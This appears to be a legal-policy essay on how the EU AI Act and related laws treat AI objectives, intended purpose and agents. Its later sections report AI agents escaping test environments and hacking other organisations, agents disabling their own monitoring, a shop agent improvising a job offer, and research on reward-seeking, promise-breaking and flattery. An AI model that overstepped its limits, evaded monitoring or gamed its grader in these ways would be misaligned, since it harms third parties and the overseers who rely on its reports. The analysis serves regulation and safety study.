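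The manager's request is harder to classify. It probably fits best as a goal that arises from interaction with the environment, and the OECD accepts that prompts can add objectives. It isn't an explicit objective in the Commission's sense, because the developer didn't encode it, and it isn't an unstated goal either. The request also determines what the answer is for, which sounds more like a purpose, but the Act reserves "intended purpose" for the use the provider intends. So although the request turns a document assistant into a recruitment tool, it counts as an objective at most, and objectives don't determine anyone's duties under the Act.

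A system prompt can blur the distinction in another way. If the provider instructs an assistant to help the personnel department choose applicants, the model pursues that as a goal, and a regulator can treat the same instruction as evidence of the provider's intended purpose. The distinction works best when the provider decides the task. When users decide it, the Act needs another rule to determine who has duties arising from their requests.

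Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. The rule resembles the Slovenian proposal of 2021 and can leave an employer or a school responsible for a model it can't retrain. In 2026 the Commission proposed a reading of "intended purpose" that would put more of the responsibility on developers.

### A product sold for everything

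The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe what a system does and what it is for, "leaving no ambiguity". If they intend it for several settings, they should describe those settings.

Paragraph 12 applies when a provider's contracts, instructions, advertising or technical documents present a system as broadly applicable without consistently ruling out high-risk uses. The Commission then deems those uses part of the system's intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A sentence in the terms of service excluding such uses is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. Under the 2021 draft of the Act, a developer could stay out of the high-risk rules by not mentioning a purpose, but under paragraph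 12 that omission could make its product high-risk.

The Commission starts from the Act's definition of intended purpose, which counts sales materials and statements as evidence. On this view, a company that advertises an assistant for any task at work has advertised it for recruitment too. The rule about terms of service also makes sense, since buyers are more likely to have seen the advertisement than the terms.

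Providers have reasons to object to the paragraph, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes as effectively creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The firm warns that the standard may be hard to meet. Many providers mention human resources, recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing, so excluding high-risk uses in their terms may not be enough to avoid the presumption.

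Another objection is that the Act defines intended purpose as the use "specified" in the provider's materials, and it is odd to call a use specified if nobody mentioned it. The Commission also writes in paragraph 10 that reasonably foreseeable misuse is outside the intended purpose by definition, but in paragraph 12 it uses foreseeability as a reason to include a use. Its best answer is probably that misuse means using a product contrary to its description, so it is hard to misuse a product that the company describes as suitable for everything.

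The strongest objection may be the practical one. Paragraph 12 refers to high-risk uses in general, so a provider that excludes nothing could face the almost unlimited testing that the French presidency's text of May 2022 would have required. Most providers would probably prefer to exclude the high-risk uses, and paragraph 12 would then mainly stop them from advertising the uses they had excluded.

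### Who is responsible when the assistant ranks applicants?

The result in the hiring case depends on what the developer has published, even if the manager types the same request and gets the same shortlist.

| What the developer publishes | Status under the draft | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Advertises help with any task at work and excludes nothing | High-risk | The developer |
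| Excludes hiring in its terms of service, but promotes the assistant to recruiters | High-risk | The developer |
| Excludes hiring clearly in all its materials | Not high-risk when sold | Probably the employer, if the manager ranks applicants anyway |

In the first two cases, the employer is a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority, and has lighter duties. The system can still be high-risk even though the manager reads the shortlist and makes the final choice. *Draft guidelines AI systems*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that this is because the Commission treats human oversight as something the Act requires of high-risk systems.

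In the third case, the employer is in the same position as the teacher who marked essays with somebody else's model. Amendments adopted in 2026 help only in some cases. Under the new version of Article 25, reproduced in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the original provider must give the new one documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

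Together, that exception and paragraph 12 mean the duty would rarely apply to developers of general-purpose assistants. A developer can keep such an assistant out of the high-risk category only by consistently excluding high-risk uses, and one that does so has probably also met the condition for not having to help. The duty would still be useful for narrower products, such as a translation program that an immigration office adapts to assess asylum claims.

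Paragraph 12 also concerns what providers write, and doesn't expressly require them to make an assistant refuse the uses they exclude. A provider could put "not for hiring" in all its materials and still sell an assistant that ranks CVs whenever someone asks. Regulators might decide that such an exclusion isn't genuine, but the draft leaves this open.

The Commission extended the consultation by a month from its original deadline of 23 June and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. The Commission appears not to have published it by early December. Like the guidelines on the definition, the final version will not bind the courts.

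### Several agents, one purpose

The AI Act doesn't define an AI agent, but the Commission discusses agents in the draft guidelines. Under these guidelines, regulators should classify several AI systems that form part of a larger one as a single system. The commentary *European Commission draft guidelines high risk AI classification* quotes the Commission as extending this to agentic systems whose linked actions serve "in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose". The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* says this is meant to prevent circumvention.

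A company might divide recruitment among three agents, one to summarise CVs, another to compare the summaries with the job description and a third to arrange interviews. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, and the company could claim the exemption for each agent. But under the draft, it would lose the exemption if the combined system influenced key aspects of the hiring decision.

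However, the rule depends on an *intended* high-risk purpose. It works well for a company that set out to automate recruitment. But if the shop agent decides to hire a Saturday assistant and asks a second agent to rank the applicants, their linked actions serve a purpose that neither the owner nor the developer chose. Paragraph 12 might still cover the shop agent if its developer sold it as able to run any part of a business. If the developer sold it only for ordering stock and setting prices, there may be no intended high-risk purpose to which either rule could apply.

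### Can an agent have a fixed purpose?

Agents are easy to classify as AI under the Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a paper from April 2026, argues that they meet every element of Article 3(1). The shop agent meets the clause on objectives. It also acts without a person controlling each step, infers which supplier to use, and makes decisions that affect money and goods.

*Mind the Gap* (March 2026) and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that a static intended purpose can't describe a system that chooses its own steps. This is compatible with the first view, since an agent can meet the definition of AI even if the duties that follow don't suit it well. A provider has to assess risks, choose tests and write instructions for a stated purpose before selling the system, but an agent may find new uses for its abilities every day.

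Arguably, a purpose needn't list every step. "Running a small shop" is a purpose, and changing supplier is a means of achieving it. This argument works for most of what the agent does, but it fails when a step is itself on the Act's high-risk list, as hiring is. Article 25 doesn't clearly help, because it makes a person or company that changes a system's purpose responsible for the result. The owner asked for a profit and changed nothing, and the agent can't have legal duties of its own.

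The law firm Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* suggests that providers start by keeping an inventory of an agent's external actions, the data and systems it can reach, and the people it can affect. This is more practical than listing purposes, because the provider usually knows which tools it has connected even if it can't predict what the agent will do with them. But some tools are nearly as general as the model. For example, the entry "can send e-mail" would cover ordering crisps, rejecting an applicant and deceiving a supplier.

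Bristows also points to a tension between agents and Article 14, which requires human oversight suited to a high-risk system's autonomy and risks. People buy agents largely to avoid supervising every step. An owner could approve only certain actions, such as job offers and large payments, but the provider would have to know in advance which actions need approval.

### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic ran an experiment much like the shop case in 2025. In *Project Vend*, it and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They told the model that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to generate profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, set prices, message customers and ask people to restock the shelves.

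Its net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800, most steeply after it bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also let customers talk it into discounts and gave some items away.

Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to customers' requests. If so, a habit learned in training conflicted with the instruction to make a profit. The experiment doesn't prove this, because poor arithmetic and a failure to learn from past mistakes could explain some of the same losses, and the customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed testing the model. Newer models did better in a second phase later that year.

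The Commission's definition easily covers such an agent, since both the profit target and a tendency to please customers inferred from its behaviour would count as objectives. The agent's intended purpose is less informative. Running a vending machine isn't on the high-risk list, so the high-risk rules would not require a provider in Europe to test for either tendency. That seems reasonable when the only loss is a few hundred dollars of the owner's money. In the second phase, though, the agent offered an employee a job as a security officer at a wage below California's legal minimum. One improvised job offer is very different from screening applicants, which is on the list, but nobody had asked the agent to recruit staff.

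Anthropic also added a second agent in that phase to act as chief executive and set targets for the shopkeeper, so some of the shopkeeper's objectives came from another AI system. This would have complicated an argument over "human-defined objectives", but it makes no difference under the present wording.

### The OECD defines agents by their goals

In February 2026, the OECD published a paper on agentic AI that defines agents by the goals they pursue. Pursuing a goal is meant to separate agents from other AI, whereas the reference to objectives in the OECD's general definition of AI excludes hardly any system. Russell and Norvig's textbook similarly distinguishes goal-based agents from simpler machines that only react.

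It is hard to decide how much a system must pursue a goal to count as an agent. The shop agent works towards a profit for weeks, while a spam filter classifies a message and stops. The chat assistant is somewhere in between, because it may choose criteria, read forty CVs and revise its shortlist before it answers the manager, which takes perhaps a minute. Lawmakers who wanted to give agents special duties would have to decide whether that is enough, and could do so more easily by referring to the number of steps, the tools available or how long the system can act without approval.

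Such a law would also have to settle whose account of the goal counts. The AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office had instructions to pursue profit, but an observer who saw only its discounts might have concluded that it had a different goal. Either goal would make it an agent, but the difference would matter if the law also required the provider to state the agent's goal accurately. The OECD's paper is not legislation, but lawmakers may well look to its definition, since they copied the OECD's definitions of 2019 and 2023.

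### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July. It didn't change the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). Its changes to Article 3 were a new definition of "safety component" and two definitions of company size.

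The European Union also didn't define agents, although "Agentic AI" appears in a new annex. The annex lists codes for the kinds of system that an inspection body is qualified to assess. One code covers generative systems, including those built on general-purpose models. Another covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". An agent built on a language model seems to fit both codes, despite the exclusion in the second. The overlap should matter little, because the codes don't decide which systems are high-risk.

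The amendments also added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the system's design or abilities make this a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. An organisation that uses the system breaks the ban only if it does so to make such material.

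This approach fits general-purpose systems better than intended purpose alone. The developer of a general image generator can't avoid the ban by calling its product a tool for artists, because what the product can readily do also counts. The developer has to take measures such as refusal training or filters, whereas paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft mainly concerns what the developer writes. The approach would be harder to apply to hiring. Ranking applicants is usually lawful and the aim is to have it done fairly, so a provider can't simply block it.

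| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition of an AI system and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and the Commission's powers to enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans, and the duty to mark generated content for systems already on sale before August |
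| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The high-risk rules for recruitment were originally due in August 2026 but were delayed, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly gained time. That is fair for general-purpose assistants and recruitment, since the employer and the developer still don't know for certain which of them will have the provider's duties. The new bans are a more substantial change.

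The delay also creates a transitional exemption. If a high-risk system is on the market before the new date, the Act will not apply to its provider until the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A credit-scoring program could remain unchanged, and therefore exempt, for years. Developers replace the models behind chat assistants far more often, so the exemption for these assistants would probably be short, although the amendments leave room for argument about which changes are significant.

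### When an agent escapes from a test

The first major dispute over how the Act applies to agents involves OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations in 2026. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. It could fine the companies up to 3% of their yearly sales. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

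The companies' best argument is the Act's exemption for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market, with an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act still covers. An agent's attack on a stranger's server happens in the real world but might not count as such testing, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system *for its intended purpose*, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. Nobody planned these trials, and the agents weren't meant to hack other organisations. Read literally, the exception might therefore leave an accidental attack on a real company exempt, while bringing a careful trial in a real office under the Act.

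That would be a strange result, and the Commission has another option. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's statement that providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. On this view, compliance depends on whether the company managed its model's risks properly, and the escape is evidence that it didn't. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the case similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

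Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also reported that lawyers disagree about how far this argument goes. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. Its enforcement powers fit that approach. The Commission can have a product restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but there is nothing to recall if the company never released it. The exemption should be weaker if the tested model was already on sale, because the testing would not have come before its release. However, companies often test unreleased versions, so this would not settle every case.

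The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. This suggests that the Commission reads at least some of the Act's duties, including reporting, as applying to what happens during testing. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Commission already has the legal powers it needs, but that its AI Office needs more political support, money and technical expertise to use them.

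The reported arguments are about the timing of the tests and the companies' duties, and do not depend on whether the agents had objectives or what those were. A company can't easily defend itself by saying it never wanted its agent to attack anyone, because the duty to assess loss of control is meant for behaviour the developer doesn't want. Gori raises a similar question about the Product Liability Directive, an EU law that lets a manufacturer defend itself by arguing that it never meant to let a product out of its control. He asks whether that argument should be enough, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent this.

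## What research shows about the goals of general-purpose models, 2022 to 2026

The European Commission's guidelines let a regulator infer an AI system's implicit objectives from its behaviour, but they give no method for telling which goal an agent is pursuing, such as whether the shop agent aims to make a real profit or only to show one in the ledger. Researchers have tested how much a trained system's behaviour reveals about its goals, first in simple video games and later in language models.

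### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned a game by trial and error and earned a reward for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles but tended to run past the coin to the end, so it had apparently learned to go right.

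*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes another game, in which an agent earned rewards by opening boxes, and each box needed a key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were more keys than boxes, but the agent went on competently collecting keys even though most of them no longer opened anything.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* sets three conditions for it. In the new setting, the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal, and its behaviour must be inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. The first condition rules out incompetence. An agent that clears every pit but ignores the coin gives much more evidence about its aims than one that falls into a pit.

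An inspector who watched a thousand training levels would have seen the agent collect coins, but couldn't have told whether its goal was "collect the coin" or "go right". Both goals fit every one of those runs, and only moving the coin distinguishes them. It is fairly easy to think of that test in a game with one coin, but much harder to think of an equivalent test for a model that people use for everything from recipes to tax returns. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* also points out that an agent with a wrong goal may do worse if it becomes better at planning, because it then pursues that goal more competently.

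### One model, many characters

A game-playing agent seems to have one goal, but "Simulators", a 2022 essay posted on the forum LessWrong by a writer using the name janus, argued that a language model imitates goal-seekers without being one. A model that has learned to continue text can write the murderer's plans in a detective story and then the detective's, but on this view neither set of aims belongs to the model. Later forum posts called such a system "goal-agnostic", meaning roughly that it has no preferences about the outside world except those its input calls up.

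The argument is strongest for a base model, which only continues text, because further training makes a finished assistant behave much more consistently. A supporter of the argument could reply that this training mostly selects one character from the many available. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, another forum post, takes a similar approach, using "motivations" to mean high-level features inside a model that help it simulate a persona.

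If this is even partly right, a regulator who infers an objective from a model's behaviour has learned only about that model under particular instructions. Watching the shop agent bargain would teach the regulator little about how the same model would behave as a bank's assistant. The regulator would also have to decide how small a goal can be and still count. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a motivation as a way of predicting a system's outputs and makes no claim about the system's internal workings. One of its examples is "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket". By that standard, a language model has an enormous number of motivations, hardly any of which would matter to a court.

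### Scoring behaviour against a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott and colleagues, introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness, a measure of how well a proposed goal predicts what a system does. The goal is written as a utility function, which scores outcomes. The method models decision-makers that achieve the goal to different degrees but otherwise act as randomly as possible, and finds the one that best predicts the system's actual choices. The system's score is how much better this prediction is than a random guess.

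Suppose the shop agent repeatedly chooses between a cheap supplier and an expensive one, and the candidate goal is low cost. If it picks the cheap supplier a share p of the time, the score per choice is:

p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2

An agent that picks at random has a probability p = 0.5 of choosing the cheap supplier and scores 0. At p = 0.8 the score is about 0.19, and an agent that always picks the cheap supplier gets the maximum, about 0.69. A higher score therefore means that the agent's low costs are less likely to be an accident.

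The scores can't identify the right goal if several goals predict the same choices. If the cheaper supplier also has the nearer warehouse, "keep costs down" and "keep deliveries short" get identical scores. This is the same ambiguity as in the coin problem, and a more accurate calculation doesn't remove it. To tell the two goals apart, the regulator needs to see the choices made in a week when the cheaper supplier is farther away.

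*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It identifies conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott's definition. It also criticises the main alternative, looking for goals in a model's internal states, because researchers still have to decide which internal patterns count as a goal. The paper recommends instead studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with several agents. That may be good advice for scientists, but it would not help an official who has to decide about one product by a deadline.

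*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, asked language models which options they preferred across many scenarios and checked whether the answers fit a single consistent ranking. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, but water to tea, has no such ranking. The models' answers fit one to a significant degree, and the fit was better in more capable models. The paper concludes that models develop value systems that developers did not explicitly program.

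This counts against the idea that a language model has no preferences of its own, although a supporter could reply that a well-trained model imitates one consistent character. The evidence is also limited to stated choices. Like a person, a model that ranks outcomes consistently when asked may not follow that ranking when running a shop. A consistent ranking gives regulators a reason to test what the model does in the situations the ranking covers.

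### Setting the grader against the user

The most direct recent test makes two possible goals conflict. When an automatic grader scores a model's work during training, the model could learn to do what its users or developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. The two goals produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what people want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what the model had learned about the grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, worked as follows:

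1. They wrote a description of a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. A language model expanded each authority's side into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents described what the authorities reward and did not show AI models acting on it.
3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on a set with the preferences swapped.
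4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

Most of the preferences were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks in code, so that neither choice was better. The researchers had first tried changing only one authority's preference, but this didn't work, because a model that learns that the grader likes double quotes may infer that users like them too, and use them to satisfy users. Giving two authorities conflicting preferences rules out that explanation. To check the method, the researchers also trained three models to satisfy a known authority, and the method identified the correct authority each time on short programming tasks.

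Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish its work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it after learning that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
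|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version already broke the promise nearly that often before reading any documents. The 9% is more striking because it shows that this version could keep its promises, and mostly did once it had learned that honesty was rewarded. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on style.

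The result concerns versions of one model that the public never used, on a narrow range of tasks, and it may not carry over to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a forum post from 4 December about a course project, reported that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The project was small, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained with automatic grading turns out like o3.

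A model can aim to satisfy its grader without doing anything wrong. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Alexander Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, gives the example of a model that notices it could rig a program to pass its tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and writes the program properly. An inspector would see honest work, because the model would act differently from an honest one only if it concluded that nobody was checking.

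Telling a model in a prompt what the grader prefers is a poor substitute for the documents. Højmark and colleagues found some models that recognised such a prompt as a test and chose the user's preference because they expected the test to reward it. A regulator who relied on the prompt might therefore give a good mark to the behaviour the test was meant to catch.

### How training can spread a goal nobody rewarded

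Moving the coin around during training corrects an agent that only goes right, because the agent then misses rewards. Højmark and colleagues doubt that variety would correct reward-seeking in the same way, because a model that correctly works out what each grader rewards can score well everywhere.

More varied training may even encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Suppose a developer has enough computing for 10,000 training attempts. With ten kinds of task, each gets 1,000 attempts, which may be enough to instil a habit specific to that task.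 With 1,000 kinds, each gets only ten, but a strategy of working out what the grader rewards can succeed in all 10,000 attempts. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at the start.

A trait can also spread during training because it happens to accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to how closely the trait is associated with reproductive success. The paper uses reward in place of reproductive success. For example, half of an assistant's answers might flatter the user, with 60% of the flattering answers correct but only 40% of the others. If training rewards only correctness and each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its success rate, the share of flattering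 answers rises from 50% to 60% in one round. In the paper's simulations, traits associated with quality became more common although they were not part of the reward.

This makes the reward formula weak evidence about the finished model. A regulator who obtained the formula would see that the developer rewarded correct answers but would find nothing about flattery. Ruling out reward-seeking would not establish the model's goals either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that do equally well in training, though according to the post it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

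### Two disclosures about agents

In 2026, developers also had to explain what agents did outside controlled experiments. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told to find a piece of information hidden on another machine, and Anthropic had not prescribed a method. Their instructions described a closed simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

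Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, and judged that the models had pursued it recklessly and had been biased in interpreting evidence about where they were. In these cases, the models pursued a goal close to the instruction they were given. The harm came from what the instruction left out, such as which systems were off limits, which resembles the problem with fixed objectives described in the textbook.

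In its first report, in July, the company said the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated, because they often wrote this in their reasoning. By September it regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed" on that basis. Its researchers had since restarted the models from various points in the records and altered the evidence, which revealed a difference between two models that the original records alone could not have shown. Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given clearer signs that the system was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to proceed after the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation.

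In October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do things nobody had asked for, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. An outside regulator would usually have less information than OpenAI did, so it would be unlikely to give a firmer answer.

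### Courts and outward standards

Lawyers may find this search for an inner goal unnecessary. Courts can't observe people's inner goals either, and they often rely on what people say and do. In contract law, courts usually interpret someone's words as a reasonable person would have understood them, whatever the speaker privately meant.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose governing AI with objective standards of the kind that many areas of law already contain. Liability in several fields, including copyright and free speech, can depend on intention. Current AI agents don't have intentions as people do, so a company might escape liability by using software where it once used an employee. Ayres and Balkin therefore treat the people who design, deploy and use AI as the responsible parties, and the program as a risky agent acting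 for them.

If the supplier whom the haggling agent deceived had to prove an intention to deceive, the case might fail, because the shop's owner knew nothing about the lie and the agent's state of mind is at best disputed. Under an objective standard, a court could ask whether the owner or the developer took reasonable care to prevent such lies. The supplier would not need the experiments on graders and coins, although they might help to show that the risk was foreseeable.

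In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) are more willing to call an AI system's conduct intentional. They propose factors for deciding when a court should do so for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person, and apply them to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider. The two approaches could produce the same result for the supplier, but they differ on statutes that deliberately require intent, such as the Texas act's rule on discrimination. A court that attributed an intention to the software and then to its owner would widen a rule that the legislature had chosen to keep narrow.

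Standards that judge outward behavior also work better after an injury than before one. A court can decide that a provider should have prevented a lie that has already cost someone money. But a regulator who has to approve a product, or tell its provider what to test, still needs to predict what the agent will do.

### What a regulator could prove about the shop agent

A regulator with the power to demand documents could obtain records for four of the five possible meanings of "objective": the training formula, the developer's plans, the owner's instructions and a log of the agent's intermediate steps. The regulator would need to treat the log with some caution, since a model's written reasoning can omit or misstate what drives its actions. The fifth meaning is the goal the agent actually pursues, which the regulator would need an experiment to identify.

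A regulator could run many copies of the agent through the same simulated month, except that in half of the runs an accounting error would make a certain loss-making deal appear as a profit in the ledger. The agent would have enough information to notice the error. If it made the deal far more often in those runs, the regulator would have good evidence that the ledger figure affects the agent's decisions more than actual profit does. The experiments with the moved coin and the grader's swapped preferences used the same reasoning.

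Even a clear result would apply only to one version of the model, under one set of instructions, in situations like those in the test. The agent might also have recognised the simulation. And the result would not show whether the agent pursued the ledger figure for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding replacement by a better shopkeeper. Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a definition of reward-seeking that leaves this distinction open.

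Tools for identifying a model's objectives may improve. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training an AI system to answer questions about other models by turning each question into an experiment. One of the questions is whether a model has "an objective it wouldn't admit to if asked directly". This was still a research plan in July 2026, so regulators could not yet rely on such a tool.

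For now, a regulator could show that an agent lies to suppliers much more often when lying improves the ledger, and could require the provider to reduce the rate, but could not reliably prove that improving the ledger was the agent's objective. Legal duties are therefore much easier to enforce if they depend on how often the agent lies than if they depend on its objective in lying.

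## Definitions that leave objectives out

Because regulators can't reliably prove an agent's objective, a drafter might prefer a definition of AI that doesn't mention one. Such definitions are common. Weitzel found that only a third of the hundred official definitions he surveyed mention objectives, while 54% refer to autonomy or decision-making and 46% to learning.

Weitzel also argues that the usual wording can fail when a law matters most. If AI means a system that pursues "human-defined objectives", an agent that has escaped human control and pursues something else may no longer count as AI. He thinks "explicit or implicit objectives" has the same flaw, because an implicit objective is normally one that an explicit objective implies, and an owner's instructions don't imply a goal that conflicts with them. The OECD and the European Commission avoid this result by counting objectives that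 a system learns from data. But a judge relying only on the statute and a dictionary could agree with Weitzel. He prefers the wording of the US standards agency NIST, which kept the OECD's "objectives" but dropped the adjectives. Other proposals omit objectives entirely.

### Starting from the decision

US senators introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its first definition. The bill regulated the "automated decision system", a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making, that impacts consumers". It listed machine learning and other AI techniques only as examples of how such a process might work. In the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Ben Winters connects the bill to scandals of the time, including an Amazon algorithm that led to discriminatory outcomes.

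A 2022 revision was even broader, covering any computational system, software or process whose output "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". It excluded only "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting and data storage. The definition would cover a spreadsheet, which is a common complaint about broad definitions of AI. B Cavello, who wrote the handbook's entry on this version, accepts this because a spreadsheet can have serious consequences if people use it to make serious decisions.

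Other terms limited the bill to companies above a certain size and to "critical decisions" about matters such as a person's education, work, healthcare or housing. But its duties extended to the whole procedure in which a company used the software. That scope matters because a program that correctly applies a landlord's unfair rule for choosing tenants only spreads the unfairness faster. Congress passed neither version, and the 2022 bill's supporters reintroduced it in June 2025.

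The California Privacy Protection Agency completed binding rules based on a similar idea in September 2025. The rules give people the right to learn about a business's use of "automated decisionmaking technology" and to opt out of it. They define this as technology that uses personal information and computation to take the place of human decision-making, either completely or to a substantial degree. Technology falls outside the definition if a person who understands its output reviews it, considers the other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The rules also exclude spreadsheets, calculators and spam filters, but only if these don't replace human decision-making.

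In the hiring case, whether the assistant meets California's definition would depend on how the manager uses the shortlist. If the manager reads all forty CVs and treats the assistant's ranking as one opinion, the assistant doesn't meet it. If the manager interviews the top ten and never opens the other thirty CVs, the assistant has arguably replaced a human decision about thirty people. The 2022 bill would cover the assistant in both situations, since its ranking is a basis for the decision.

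Eleanor Tursman, who wrote the handbook's timeline, observes that the 2019 bill's definition needed no update after ChatGPT appeared, whereas the OECD revised its own. This is plausible because the bill's definition depends on how people use a system, not on what its developer built it for. But Congress never enacted the bill, so no company or court has had to apply the definition to a chat assistant.

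Agents may be more difficult because the 2022 bill doesn't define "decision", which could mean either a mental process or a result with consequences. Cavello thinks a company's lawyers might exploit this ambiguity, and that drafters may need to revisit the word now that agents carry out long series of actions. The bill's supporters probably meant a result, since the examples in their press release fit that meaning.

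A larger gap is harm that doesn't involve an important decision about a person, such as whether to give them a job or a loan. OpenAI's models made no such decision when they broke into Hugging Face. The shop's haggling agent is an automated decision system under the 2022 wording because its calculations are a basis for deciding what to offer a supplier. But lying to the supplier isn't a critical decision, so the bill would not have required anyone to prevent it. Adding more kinds of critical decision would help only if legislators could predict which ones agents will make.

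### Naming techniques and outputs

Canada's government proposed a definition based on methods and outputs in its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, which it introduced in June 2022. Weitzel reproduces the definition, which covers a technological system that works at least partly autonomously and processes data "related to human activities". The system must use "a genetic algorithm, a neural network, machine learning or another technique" to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions.

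Canada's definition thus included content five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a birthday poem would have counted whether or not it is a prediction. The chat assistant would also have qualified without anyone having to identify its objective. Producing an output is enough to satisfy the phrase "in order to", even though the phrase refers to a purpose.

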